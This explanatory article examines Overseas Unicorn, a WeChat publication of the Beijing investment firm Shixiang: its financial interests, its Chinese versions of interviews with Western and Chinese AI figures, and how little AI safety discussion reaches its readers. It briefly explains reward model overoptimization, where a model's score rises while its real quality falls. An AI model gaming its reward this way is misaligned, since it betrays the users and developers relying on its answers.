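# Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) and its Chinese versions of interviews with Western AI leaders

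## What is Overseas Unicorn, and who publishes it?

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽) is a Chinese research publication on WeChat, the app most people in China use for messaging and much of their reading. Its WeChat ID is unicornobserver, and it is owned by Shixiang (拾象科技), a technology investment firm in Beijing. "Unicorn" is investors' slang for a private start-up worth a billion dollars or more. Shixiang publishes studies of such companies as well as interviews. It conducts some of the interviews itself, and others are Chinese articles based on what people at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and other Western AI companies have said elsewhere.

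Those people use a few terms that need defining. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Scaling laws are observed patterns in which models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI, whether through misuse or through systems acting against human intentions. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Shixiang's podcast, 海外独角兽, started in March 2023 under the English name Alignment.

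### How an official account works

An official account (公众号) is a publishing channel inside WeChat. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, written for English speakers who want to follow Chinese AI news, compares the system to Substack, the newsletter platform. Anyone can open an account. Subscribers get its articles in their feeds, and WeChat users read and share articles every day, so a piece can reach readers well beyond the account's subscribers.

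Government offices, news outlets and companies all publish this way. A ministry's notice and an investment firm's research may appear in the same feed, so subscribers have to check who runs each account to know what kind of source it is.

Restrictions on comments are common on WeChat, ChinaTalk's writers warn, and readers have trouble finding context there beyond the article itself. This makes it harder to learn what a translation has left out. Zilan Qian, a ChinaTalk contributor, compared her own article on AI companions with the shortened Chinese version that the business outlet 36Kr ran. The editors had removed her comparison of American and Chinese regulation, along with a section tying Beijing's interest in AI boyfriends to the falling birth rate. She guessed that they did so partly for political reasons and partly for length. Only someone with both texts could have noticed the cuts,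 and with comments restricted, that person may have no way to tell other readers. 36Kr is a different publisher, and its editing is not evidence about Shixiang's. But anyone who reads only a shortened translation on WeChat has to trust the publisher's choice of what to cut, which is a reason to ask who the publisher is and what it wants.

### The firm and its people

Shixiang has between 11 and 50 employees, and offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, according to ZoomInfo's *Shixiang Tech*, a commercial database entry that may be inaccurate. Shixiang presents itself as a research-driven fund, and it invests in AI labs, robotics, AI for science and companies built around AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

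Li Guangmi (李广密) is the firm's founder and chief executive, and its most prominent public voice. By September 2024 he had recorded four podcast episodes with the business journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺) about the race to build large AI models. Penny, a co-founder of Shixiang who is credited only by that name on the podcast, started Overseas Unicorn. Siqi is head of content for both the firm and the account, and had a production credit on the first episode.

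In April 2026 Penny and Siqi recorded an episode with two research colleagues: Cage, who leads AI research and follows private companies, and Feihong, who studies listed software and hardware companies. Shixiang introduced the recording as the start of an effort to share its internal thinking and arguments publicly. Some of the people who research companies for the fund therefore also address the public, and the material they present is partly the firm's own research.

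Shixiang calls this practice "open-source" research. It seems to use the term more loosely than software developers do, to mean publishing research that a fund would normally keep to itself. In the podcast's general description, Shixiang gives the purpose as closing an information gap and connecting outstanding minds around the world. It doesn't specify whose gap, but the same description mentions visits to Silicon Valley and conversations with staff and investors at leading technology companies, so the gap is presumably between those circles and readers of Chinese.

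In the description, Shixiang also says it produced nearly 200 in-depth studies over three years, with analyses of more than 150 leading unicorns. The description is undated, but Shixiang calls the podcast brand new in it, and the first episode came out on 30 March 2023. The figures therefore very likely date from early 2023, which would mean the research began around 2020. Nearly 200 studies in three years is rather more than one a week, a lot for a firm of that size. Shixiang has kept publishing since, so the present total is higher and may be much higher.

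In 2023 Shixiang described 海外独角兽 as a platform for research on unicorns and industry trends. By April 2026, 海外独角兽 described its account as an AI research platform and its podcast as a place for observing Silicon Valley and talking with the most authoritative voices in AI.

### The AGIX index

In June 2024 Shixiang launched a stock index, AGIX. It said it had screened more than a thousand companies and kept about 50, which it grouped into AI hardware, infrastructure and applications. Shixiang hoped AGIX would be used to gauge AGI, as many investors use the Nasdaq-100 to gauge the internet business.

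Within weeks, on 18 July 2024, the German index provider Solactive (2024) announced that the New York asset manager KraneShares had listed a fund on the Nasdaq under the ticker AGIX. The fund follows the Solactive Etna Artificial General Intelligence Index, which has the same three groups of companies as Shixiang's index. Shixiang had given its index the Bloomberg ticker SOLEAGIX, which appears to combine Solactive, Etna and AGIX. The two are almost certainly the same index, but neither Solactive nor KraneShares names Shixiang. KraneShares' *AGIX ETF*, a set of questions and answers for investors, credits the index's scoring system to a firm called Etna Capital Management. Shixiang's link to the American fund is therefore an inference, and it would be a mistake to treat the fund's holdings as Shixiang's own.

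Those holdings still matter here because they include a company whose staff appear in the account's articles. The fund keeps at least 80% of its net assets in shares from the index and adds a few direct stakes in private companies. It bought into Anthropic in February 2025 and into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that July; the xAI stake became a SpaceX stake after the two companies merged. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic made up 2.76% of the portfolio and SpaceX 3.56%. KraneShares attributes a little over a fifth of the fund's performance up to February 2026 to the private stakes. If Shixiang earns anything from the fund's success, it gains a little when Anthropic's value rises.

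Solactive also offers a financial view of AGI, defining it as highly autonomous systems that could match and then surpass people in economically valuable work. This is close to the definition given above, but puts more weight on economic value and less on reasoning.

### The stake in DeepSeek

Shixiang's larger known investment is in a Chinese company, DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI developer that Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋) founded. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), citing a regulatory filing, put the round at about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026), an article in the newspaper *National Business Daily*, repeated earlier press reports that Shixiang invested about 1.5 billion yuan, which is some $220 million at Caixin's exchange rate and about 3%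 of the round. Tencent reportedly invested about 10 billion yuan. The newspaper asked several of the bigger investors to confirm the details and got no answer.

Registry data from November 2026 are firmer. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reported that an entity linked to Shixiang holds about 3.35% of the partnership through which investors joined DeepSeek's second round. The press reported that the round raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion afterwards. If those figures are right, and if each investor's share of the partnership is proportional to what it paid, Shixiang paid roughly 3.5 billion yuan for a little under 0.6% of DeepSeek. The same calculation gives about 10 billion yuan for Tencent, which matches earlier press reports, so the estimate is probably not far off. DeepSeek has not commented on the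 amounts.

Most outside investors in DeepSeek's first funding round reportedly got no vote, but they did get preferential access to financial information and priority in later rounds. Neither DeepSeek nor the investors confirmed these terms. Shixiang stands to gain or lose money depending on how DeepSeek does, but under these terms it cannot steer the company.

Shixiang had been publishing about DeepSeek well before the reported investment. In June 2025 it released a podcast conversation with Xin Huajian (辛华剑), who worked on DeepSeek-Prover, a DeepSeek model for formal mathematics. By that September it was recommending one of its own articles, which made several judgements about DeepSeek. Publishing research before investing is consistent with a fund that studies companies before it buys, and also with a small firm that uses publishing to gain access to founders. A venture capital manager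 told 叶 that wanting to invest in DeepSeek did not mean Liang would take your money. When founders can choose among investors, a reputation for serious research helps, and free articles are a fairly cheap way to build one.

### What this could do to the choice of interviews

These interests are more likely to affect which interviews appear than what each one contains. People at Western AI companies say far more in English than one account could translate into Chinese, so Shixiang has to choose. A researcher at a fund will want to know which lab is ahead, what it will sell next and how much computing power it needs. A long discussion of how to test a model for deception answers fewer of those questions, and an argument for slowing AI development conflicts with the fund's investments. Interviews about commercial questions could therefore crowd out the other two kinds without anyone suppressing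 them. A firm that hopes to join a founder's next funding round also has a reason to interview that founder politely.

Shixiang sometimes puts its articles and its financial products side by side. In the notes to its September 2024 podcast episode about a new OpenAI model, it recommends an article titled "OpenAI co-founder: RLHF is the secret weapon of superintelligence". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.) The next title on the list is a question about how to take part in a new upswing in AI. A passage below it covers the AGIX index, which Shixiang offers to investors as a tool for capturing "AI-alpha", meaning returns above the market's.

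The articles are free, however, so Shixiang has no need to flatter subscribers to keep their fees. It is also open about owning the account. And an investor needs accurate information more than most publishers do, because a fund that misjudges a lab loses money. If the articles come from the fund's own research, as the April 2026 episode suggests, they should reflect some of the same care about accuracy.

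It applies better to the accuracy of what a fund publishes than to its choice of what to publish. A fund can publish only the arguments that make the field look attractive and leave out the worrying ones it knows about a company, without printing anything false. Offering the articles for free doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since the fund can still gain reputation and access to deals. ChinaTalk advises readers to take the findings of Alibaba's in-house research institute "with a grain of salt" because of who owns it, while adding that its work is interesting anyway, and the same advice applies to Shixiang.

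The direction of any bias is less obvious. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a firm with money in DeepSeek and perhaps an indirect interest in Anthropic has no simple reason to favour either camp. It does have a reason to want AI as a whole to be big and to arrive soon, which would tilt its account towards optimism about progress more than towards any particular lab. It could still cover AI safety, because investors have to follow events that quickly change a lab's value, such as holding back a model over failed tests or running into trouble with a regulator. The reading list for Shixiang's first podcast episode, in March 2023, included an article with "AI Safety" in its title.

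## Which interviews has it carried, and in what form?

That reading list from March 2023 is the earliest of nine that 海外独角兽 has included in the notes to its fourteen podcast episodes, one list per episode. The other five episodes, all released in June 2025, have only a one-sentence summary in the podcast's listing. The nine lists link to just over forty of the account's WeChat articles. These are a small part of its output, and Shixiang chose them to suit the episodes.

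About ten of the articles are studies of single companies by Shixiang's researchers. Seven are interviews that the account conducted itself. Seven more look like compiled translations (编译), which are Chinese versions of a foreign text or talk that an editor may shorten, reorder, retitle or annotate. The rest are mostly forecasts, essays on technical trends and written versions of podcast episodes.

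The main clue to whether an interview is the account's own is the wording of its title. Shixiang labels its own interviews 专访 (exclusive interview) or 对谈 (conversation), usually followed by the guest's name or position. The titles of the seven probable translations have no such label. They give a job description, then a colon or similar break, then a claim or a list of topics. A missing label is weaker evidence than a label, because an editor could leave it off one of the account's own interviews or compile an essay from several talks by the same person.

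### The probable translations

| Title | In English | Existed by | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 创始人的AGI预言:AI Safety、Scaling laws 与 GPT-20 | An OpenAI founder's AGI prophecy: AI safety, scaling laws and GPT-20 | 30 March 2023 | Not identified |
| Notion CEO:为什么 RAG 会彻底改变知识型工作? | Notion CEO: why will RAG transform knowledge work? | 24 April 2024 | Ivan Zhao |
| Perplexity CEO:AI 创业公司要先做产品,后做模型 | Perplexity CEO: AI start-ups should build the product first and the model later | 24 June 2024 | Aravind Srinivas |
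| OpenAI联创:RLHF是超级智能的秘密武器 | OpenAI co-founder: RLHF is the secret weapon of superintelligence | 14 September 2024 | Probably John Schulman |
| FutureHouse 联合创始人:AI Scientist 不是“全自动化科研” | FutureHouse co-founder: an AI scientist is not "fully automated research" | 19 July 2025 | Not identified |
| Flagship 创始人:AI for Science 的下一步是 Multi-agent | Flagship founder: the next step in AI for science is multi-agent | 19 July 2025 | Noubar Afeyan |
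| Claude 4 核心成员:Agent RL,RLVR 新范式,Inference 算力瓶颈 | Claude 4 core members: agent RL, the new RLVR paradigm, the inference compute bottleneck | 11 September 2025 | Probably Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken |

Each date is that of the first podcast episode to link the article, which may have been published much earlier. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model look up documents before it answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding good results, and RLVR is a type of RL in which a program can check the results, such as a sum or code. Inference means running a trained model.

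Shixiang left many of these terms in English, including "AI Safety" and "Scaling laws" in 2023, so the titles suit people who already follow the field, such as engineers and investors, better than the general public.

None of the seven titles includes the name of an interviewer or programme, so the originals have to be inferred from the speaker and subject. The best candidate for the RLHF article is Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a conversation of more than two and a half hours that the American interviewer Dwarkesh Patel released on 15 May 2024. Patel introduced Schulman as an OpenAI co-founder who had led the creation of ChatGPT. They mainly discussed post-training, which includes RLHF and is the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text.

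OpenAI has few co-founders, and Schulman is the one most closely associated with RLHF. The timing also fits, as the first known link to the Chinese article appeared four months after Patel's release. But Schulman has talked about RLHF on other occasions, so the match is only probable.

If it is right, an editor changed the headline a good deal. Patel's headline lists reasoning, RLHF and a plan for AGI in 2027. The Chinese title leaves out reasoning and the 2027 date and makes a bold claim about RLHF. The phrase "secret weapon" doesn't appear in the Dwarkesh Podcast's headline, description or chapter titles. Schulman may have used it in the conversation, or an editor may have added it.

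The source of the Claude 4 article is easier to identify. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, released on 22 May 2025, Patel talked to Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace how a model arrives at its answers. One chapter is titled "Inference compute will bottleneck AGI", which closely matches the last phrase of the Chinese headline. The headline's two other topics belong to Douglas's field. Nothing in the headline corresponds to Bricken's field or to the discussion of how countries, workers and students should prepare for AGI, though the article may still cover both.

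Shixiang appears to have published the Chinese article within twelve days of Patel's release, although it first appears in the podcast notes in September. The link in those notes contains a session number, 1748925418, which corresponds to 3 June 2025 if it is a Unix timestamp (a count of seconds since the start of 1970). Reading a link to one of the account's own interviews the same way gives 17 July 2025, two days before the matching podcast episode, so the method seems sound.

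The speaker and format of the "GPT-20" article are unclear. OpenAI had several founders, and Chinese does not mark the difference between "founder" and "founders", so the speaker could be Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman or more than one of them. The article may not be a translation of a single talk, since "prophecy" could also describe an essay that an editor assembled from several interviews.

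### Altman, Amodei, Sutskever and Hassabis

None of the forty-odd titles is identifiably an interview with any of the four Western AI leaders a reader might expect to find first. The "GPT-20" article could be an interview with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or Sutskever, its former chief scientist, but no other title fits either of them.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, probably appears indirectly. By July 2025 the account had published "Anthropic 创始人最看好的领域,AI for Science 深度解读" ("The field that Anthropic's founder is most optimistic about: an in-depth look at AI for science"). The founder is presumably Amodei, but the article seems to be an industry study with a headline that mentions him to add authority. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appears in a similar way in a study of his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Its title describes a DeepMind founder starting another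 business to build the pharmaceutical industry's equivalent of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips for other companies.

Comparisons of this sort are common in the titles of the company studies. One title from before January 2024 calls Runway, an American video-generation start-up, "the ByteDance of video generation". The studies could also bring Western leaders' opinions to the account's readers, since a researcher can quote a public interview without translating all of it. The account had published a study of Anthropic by March 2023, titled "Anthropic:出走 OpenAI,Google 站队,AGI 是天使还是魔鬼?" ("Anthropic: leaving OpenAI, Google picks a side, is AGI an angel or a devil?").

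The account may well have published interviews with all four men. Forty articles are too few to tell, and an editor choosing further reading for an episode on video memory or antibodies would have had little reason to link to an interview with Altman.

### The account's own interviews

Shixiang's own interviews are mostly with founders and researchers who are less well known than the field's leading figures. By January 2024 it had interviewed the founder of Pika Labs, a video-generation start-up, and a researcher who worked on VideoPoet, Google's video model. The Pika interview is titled "专访Pika Labs创始人:探索视频生成的GPT时刻" ("Interview with the founder of Pika Labs: exploring video generation's GPT moment"). Later guests include the chief scientist of Luma AI, another video company; Huang Kexin (黄柯鑫) of Stanford, who created the biomedical agent Biomni; and Qiao Zhuoran (乔卓然), a core contributor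 to Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies. Some of the 2025 interviews are part of a series with the English name Best Minds.

All the guests named in these titles and episode notes have Chinese names, and several of them work or have worked at American companies and universities. Qiao's employer, Chai Discovery, raised money from OpenAI. Shen Junxiao (沈俊潇), who founded the video-memory company Memories.ai, came from Meta. Shixiang can interview such people in Chinese and get first-hand accounts of American AI without translation. For its coverage of an OpenAI co-founder, it seems to have relied on what he had told someone else.

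When Overseas Unicorn conducts its own interviews, it also controls the questions. Its conversation with Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), the founder of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the best example because two English translations show how the editors worked. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* gives the publication date as 21 February 2024 and credits Tianyi, Penny and Li Guangmi with the questions, Tianyi with the editing and Scout with the layout. The podcast notes first link to the interview in August 2025, so a link in those notes can appear long after an interview was published.

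The interviewers suggested to Yang that OpenAI had, by their own estimate, at least 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for its next model, and asked what Moonshot could do that OpenAI wouldn't. They also asked whether a model company should tell a story about AGI or about a super app, an application that nearly everybody uses. Yang answered that the story depends on what investors think, and that for Moonshot both AGI and the product were goals in themselves. Investors would ask most of these questions, but the interviewers also asked technical ones, such as whether a model with an unlimited context would still need a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model.

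### How the editors presented Yang

The second translation, *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, is on the discussion forum LessWrong and includes the account's editorial introduction, which ChinaTalk replaced with its own. The editors open with the slogan "Lossless long context is everything", which they say is what they remember best from two hours of conversation. (Context is the text a model can take into account at once; "lossless" means that the model doesn't lose details when the text is very long.) The same slogan, in English, is the headline in the podcast notes. The editors also praise Yang as a founder who truly understands large models, and list his opinions that differ from the consensus.

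Their summary follows him closely on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. They write that he expects it to become obsolete, and in the interview he says first that it may not exist in the long run and then that future models won't need it. The summary is firmer than his answers on AGI. The editors write that he is confident of reaching it with the principles of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When asked about this directly, he replies that there is nothing wrong with a statistical model and that long context will be very important on the way to AGI. The editors' claim has some basis, since he does expect the idea behind the transformer to last, but they leave out his earlier remark that transformers fall short beyond familiar kinds of data.

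They treat section headings in much the same way. Each numbered section of the interview is headed with a topic and a striking claim. The claim for the AGI section is to the effect that AI is essentially a pile of scaling laws. Yang did say this, at the end of an answer about interpretability and whether models can stop making things up. The heading makes it the thesis of the whole section, which is fair enough given how often he returns to scaling.

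The same editors might naturally handle a translated talk this way, and the RLHF headline looks like the same habit. The account's titles are best read as an editor's most strongly worded version of what someone said, though Yang's hedges, at least, remain in the body of the interview.

The translators' word choices also affect what Yang seems to mean in the two English versions. He says that Moonshot wants to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the commercial philosophy of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In ChinaTalk's version, he then sees merit in "the Asian mindset towards commercialization"; in the other, he says "Oriental utilitarianism" has some merits. The first sounds like a remark about business, while the second sounds like one about civilisations. ChinaTalk links to the Chinese original and an archived copy, so readers of Chinese can check which translation is closer.

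### The podcast and its notes

Much of the podcast is the account's own conversations, some of which also have written versions. The notes to Qiao's episode link to a text version in the Best Minds series. Li Guangmi's September 2024 discussion with Zhang Xiaojun also has a written version, listed first in that episode's further reading.

The first episode was edited fairly openly. On 19 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Shixiang held a three-hour closed discussion for AI developers, founders and investors. It shortened the recording for the podcast, probably by more than half, since the last topic marker is at 73 minutes. In the episode notes, Shixiang says that the audio is edited, attributes the opinions to the guests alone, and links to the full minutes, where listeners can look for what was cut.

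Most notes contain a short introduction and a list of topics with their times, and four of them also have a glossary. In 2023 the glossary covered products such as Midjourney and general computing terms such as Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. By September 2025 it covered the mechanics of training. One entry defines "GPU bubble", the time chips sit idle because training and inference are not synchronized. None of the four glossaries has an entry for AGI, RLHF or alignment.

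The entries vary in quality. For Qiao's episode, the editors explain DockQ as a score from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted protein complex matches the real one, and add that anything above 0.23 counts as a correct fit. This is precise enough to be useful to someone reading the research. The 2023 entry for "hallucination" gives the psychological definition, a perception without an external stimulus, which doesn't help a listener who wants to know why ChatGPT makes up facts. The entry for Memories.ai, whose founder was the guest, credits the company with analysing up to ten million hours of video and building a human-like visual memory for AI, with no indication of who had tested this.

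## How much of the AI safety argument reaches its readers?

Shixiang has linked 43 different WeChat articles in the notes to its podcast, 海外独角兽. Two have titles that mention AI safety or a danger from AI, and both were on the reading list for the first episode, in March 2023. One is the OpenAI founder's "AGI prophecy", with "AI Safety" in its headline. The other is the study of Anthropic with the question about angels and devils. None of the 38 titles that Shixiang first linked after that month mentions safety, alignment or danger.

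This count includes each WeChat title once, even if several lists repeat it, and excludes untitled links and pages outside WeChat. A title counts as being about safety only if it explicitly names safety, alignment or a danger from AI. A looser rule would add the article on RLHF, a method that alignment researchers did much to develop, and one from 2023 titled "The age of AGI arrives: AGI isn't perfect, but people make mistakes too", bringing the total to four out of 43. Seven titles mention AGI.

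The 43 are not a random sample. Nine come from a single list on drug discovery and AI for science, where few editors would think of adding an essay on alignment. The 2024 lists are better evidence because they accompany episodes about the progress of large models and include "How far are we from AGI?" and "Can scaling lead to AGI?". An article on what might go wrong with AGI would have fitted there, but judging by the titles, none was included.

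Titles can also be a poor guide to content. In 2023 Dwarkesh Patel released *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a two-hour conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast. On Apple Podcasts its title continues with "Scaling, Alignment, & AI Progress", which would pass the test, but on Patel's website its subtitle is "The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough", which would fail. Patel and Amodei spend 31 consecutive minutes on bioterrorism, cybersecurity, alignment and misuse. An Overseas Unicorn article with a purely commercial headline could likewise discuss safety at length.

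### From "Alignment" to white-collar work

The topic lists in the podcast notes are closer to the content. Shixiang has published timestamped lists for eight episodes, with ninety topics in total. Only one topic, "Why does interpretability matter for large models?" from the first episode, belongs to AI safety research. The speakers spent about six and a half minutes on it. They may not have been thinking of safety, since a bank or a hospital might also want to know how a model reached an answer before relying on it.

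That episode's reading list includes the only item from outside WeChat on any of the nine lists, an OpenAI paper called "Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization". In RLHF, developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the main model to score well with it. Because the predictions are imperfect, if training goes on too long, the main model's score keeps rising while its answers get worse by people's real standards. This is a basic problem in alignment, and a listener who followed the link would have found a technical account of it in English.

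Shixiang called its podcast Alignment in the notes to the first two episodes, the second of which came out in January 2024. By April it had dropped the name. Shixiang didn't explain in the notes why it chose the name or why it dropped it. It may have meant the word loosely, in the business sense of getting people to agree, so the change is not good evidence that it lost interest in safety.

The April 2026 episode has eleven topics, mostly about coding, agents and where investment will go. The four Shixiang colleagues discussed why only model companies can build a production-grade harness, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. They also asked why Silicon Valley's venture capitalists had suddenly turned to chips, and how to keep errors from compounding in a chain of agents. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time.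 Engineers would worry about this reliability problem even if no model ever acted against its developers' intentions.

Two of the colleagues' concerns come closer to the safety debate. In the topic on coding, they say people write under 5% of code, down from 70–80%, and call the loop of semi-automated AI research the most frightening part. Safety researchers worry about the same loop, because AI that speeds up its own development leaves people less time to find and correct its faults. But the remark is only one phrase in a topic about productivity, and "frightening" may partly express admiration.

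The other concern is work. Shixiang predicted at the end of 2025 that "we may be the last generation of white-collar workers", and in the episode notes it asks what people should do if AI takes over all the execution, calling this a philosophical question that nobody can avoid. A few topics earlier, though, the colleagues treat the same development as a market, describing white-collar wages as a $40 trillion pool that OpenAI and Anthropic are after.

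Part of the change since 2023 may have come from the Western interviews themselves. When Patel interviewed Amodei again in 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast divided the conversation into seven chapters on subjects such as scaling, profits, regulation and China, none of them on alignment. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, describes "essentially no talk about alignment at all", although Amodei remains concerned about catastrophic risks. Even a complete Chinese translation would have told readers little about alignment.

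This can't explain the April 2026 episode, because Shixiang's staff chose its subjects themselves. The contrast with 2023 is also smaller than the podcast's old name suggests. Developers, founders and investors spent most of the first episode discussing what GPT-4 could do and what companies could build with it.

### Safety in a study of Anthropic

*Deconstructing Anthropic* (Celia, June 2026), one of the account's company studies, sets out to explain how Anthropic overtook OpenAI, but it also includes a good deal about safety. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, carried the essay in English and credited Overseas Unicorn.

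Celia attributes Anthropic's success to strategy and culture, and treats safety as part of the culture, at the core of the company's mission. Readers learn that Anthropic sincerely believes AGI could save or destroy the world, and how seriously its staff take this. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, says that if you stop anyone in a corridor and ask why they work there, they will answer "safety". Some early employees told colleagues that it would still be a good outcome if the mission succeeded and the company failed. Job candidates may be asked whether they would accept their shares becoming worthless because Anthropic had held back a model it couldn't show to be safe.

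These details convey the strength of the belief better than the reasons for it. In the passage on the mission, Celia mentions the trust that is part of Anthropic's governance structure, the company's interpretability research and its willingness to lose a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense over a conflict of values, but declines to go into any of them. Explaining any of them would have been a way into the argument, including why a powerful model might pursue aims its developers never intended, how they could find out, and who should be able to overrule a company that wants to release it anyway. Readers learn that serious people at a leading lab are afraid of AGI, but get little to help them judge whether those people are right.

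Celia mainly uses safety to explain why Anthropic keeps its staff. In data from 2021 to 2023, 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI, and about eight people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. In Celia's account, shared belief in the mission attracts talented people and keeps them from leaving or fighting over resources, which makes safety a competitive advantage. Celia calls the culture "cult-like", mostly as praise. This advantage is a sensible thing for an investor to notice, but much of the testimony comes from Anthropic employees speaking publicly about their employer.

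The choice of quotations reflects the same interest. Celia quotes a 2024 remark by Amodei about ignoring market consensus and making one's own bets, which are valuable even if only half of them turn out right. Celia also gives three reasons why coding was the right bet, including that it accelerates the development of AGI, and writes that leading labs have already entered this loop. The essay's section on the mission briefly explains why a company that thinks AGI could destroy the world would want to get there faster. It says Anthropic is trying to lead everyone along the tightrope between the two outcomes. Critics who think the race itself is the danger would want a fuller explanation.

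Although one essay can't represent the whole account, this one shows that the title count misses some safety material, and that such material can be sympathetic and quite detailed about people but contain much less about the technical problem.

### What happens to passages about China

Discussions of AI safety often involve governments, a subject Chinese editors have reasons to handle carefully. The best documented example is 36Kr's shortened version of Zilan Qian's article on AI companions. The editors cut her comparison of regulation, which was partly about safety policy. It compared a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into children's use of companion apps with the concerns about social order and childbirth in China's AI Safety Framework 2.0.

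Qian described several further changes in ChinaTalk's guide. The editors cut her account of Talkie, a Chinese companion app that disappeared from the American App Store, and her discussion of whether such apps could become a greater national security threat than TikTok. They kept her mention of the stigma attached to "leftover women", a label for unmarried women, but removed the government's part in creating it. They changed "inside the Great Firewall", a reference to China's internet censorship, to "inside the Great Wall". They also reduced her details about how the apps make money from sexual content to a general statement.

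Most of these cuts involve the Chinese state or its rivalry with the United States. If other editors worked the same way, they would probably keep an explanation of how a model might deceive its developers, but would be more likely to cut arguments about which governments should control powerful AI or whether China should be able to buy advanced chips. Amodei's 2026 interview has a good deal about these political questions. Its last chapter is about why China and America can't both have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a very large number of highly capable AI systems, and the LessWrong commentary notes that he repeated his positions on export controls and democracy.

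Such subjects can appear on WeChat, however. In February 2026, 宝玉 (2026) introduced that interview to Chinese readers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈*, on the WeChat account 宝玉AI. The questions listed in the introduction include whether China and America can each have their own country of geniuses and whether regulation will ruin everything. Listing a question is easier than translating a blunt answer to it, but readers could at least see that Amodei had discussed China and follow a link to the original video.

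Shixiang itself discusses competition between China and the United States. In its April 2024 episode, Li Guangmi and Zhang Xiaojun spent about seven minutes on how Chinese and American investment in AI infrastructure differs. That is a safer subject than Chinese regulation or American arguments for denying China chips.

### Who reads it

Shixiang's contacts are easier to document than its readership. The podcast notes for its closed meeting on GPT-4 in March 2023 list seventeen speakers, including Li. At least seven of the others came from investment firms, among them Dai Yusen (戴雨森) of ZhenFund and Xing Yaopeng (邢曜鹏) of 5Y Capital, both well-known Chinese venture funds. Li Zhifei (李志飞), who founded the voice-technology company Mobvoi (出门问问), was there too. Fu Yao (符尧), of the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, is the only speaker Shixiang lists under a research institute. Shixiang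 could therefore gather people who fund and run Chinese AI companies within days of a major release, but the meeting doesn't show how many of them read its articles.

In January 2026, Li moderated a panel at the AGI-Next Frontier Summit, which a Tsinghua University laboratory initiated. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has a transcript. The speakers were among the people with the most say over what China's leading models do: Tang Jie of Zhipu AI; Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models; Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent; and Yang Qiang, a pioneer of federated learning, which trains models across several organisations without pooling their data.

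Lin brought up safety without being asked about it. When asked about the next way of training models, he described systems that act on signals from their surroundings instead of waiting for a person's instructions. He said such systems make "behavioral safety" a bigger risk than content safety. He worried less that models would say the wrong thing than that they would do the wrong thing, such as throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared the problem to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

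It was a clear, short statement of the alignment problem by someone in a position to work on it. Li then asked whether self-improvement or automated AI researchers would bring the first breakthrough in self-learning. His other questions were about markets, agents, memory, start-ups and the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years. None was about safety, and they were much like the questions in his firm's podcast. This was a rare opportunity to ask the people building China's models how they would keep an autonomous system under control, though a moderator with four speakers can't follow up everything and the summit was about new paradigms.

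Geopolitechs' transcript also suggests that safety arguments can reach Chinese developers without translation. Lin had his own version of the concern, and Yao had worked at OpenAI. Researchers like them read English papers and know people at American labs, so Overseas Unicorn probably adds little or nothing to their knowledge of AI safety. It could matter more to investors, founders and students who don't follow the English debate closely.

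It is unclear how many such readers it has. WeChat doesn't publicly display an account's subscriber count, and Shixiang gives no figure in its podcast's description. The podcast had two ratings on the American version of Apple Podcasts, but that is almost no evidence of its audience size, since the programme is in Chinese and Shixiang also distributes it through the Chinese app Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙).

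ChinaTalk's contributors recommend more than a dozen Chinese outlets and writers in their guide, but not Overseas Unicorn. The omission is only weak evidence of a small readership, because the guide is an unfinished list of contributors' favourites, and ChinaTalk knows of the account, having translated its interview with Yang Zhilin. The guide does include AI Era (新智元), which repackages stories from Western technology media, so readers have other ways to follow American AI in Chinese.

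Showing that the account had influenced anyone's thinking about safety would take more specific evidence, such as a Chinese researcher citing one of its articles in a paper on alignment or a founder describing a product change made after reading one. No example of either is known. The best documented uses of its work are in English, namely the two translations of the Yang interview and ChainCatcher's copy of the Anthropic essay. The translations gave foreign readers a Chinese founder's opinions, and the essay gave them a Chinese investor's view of an American company.
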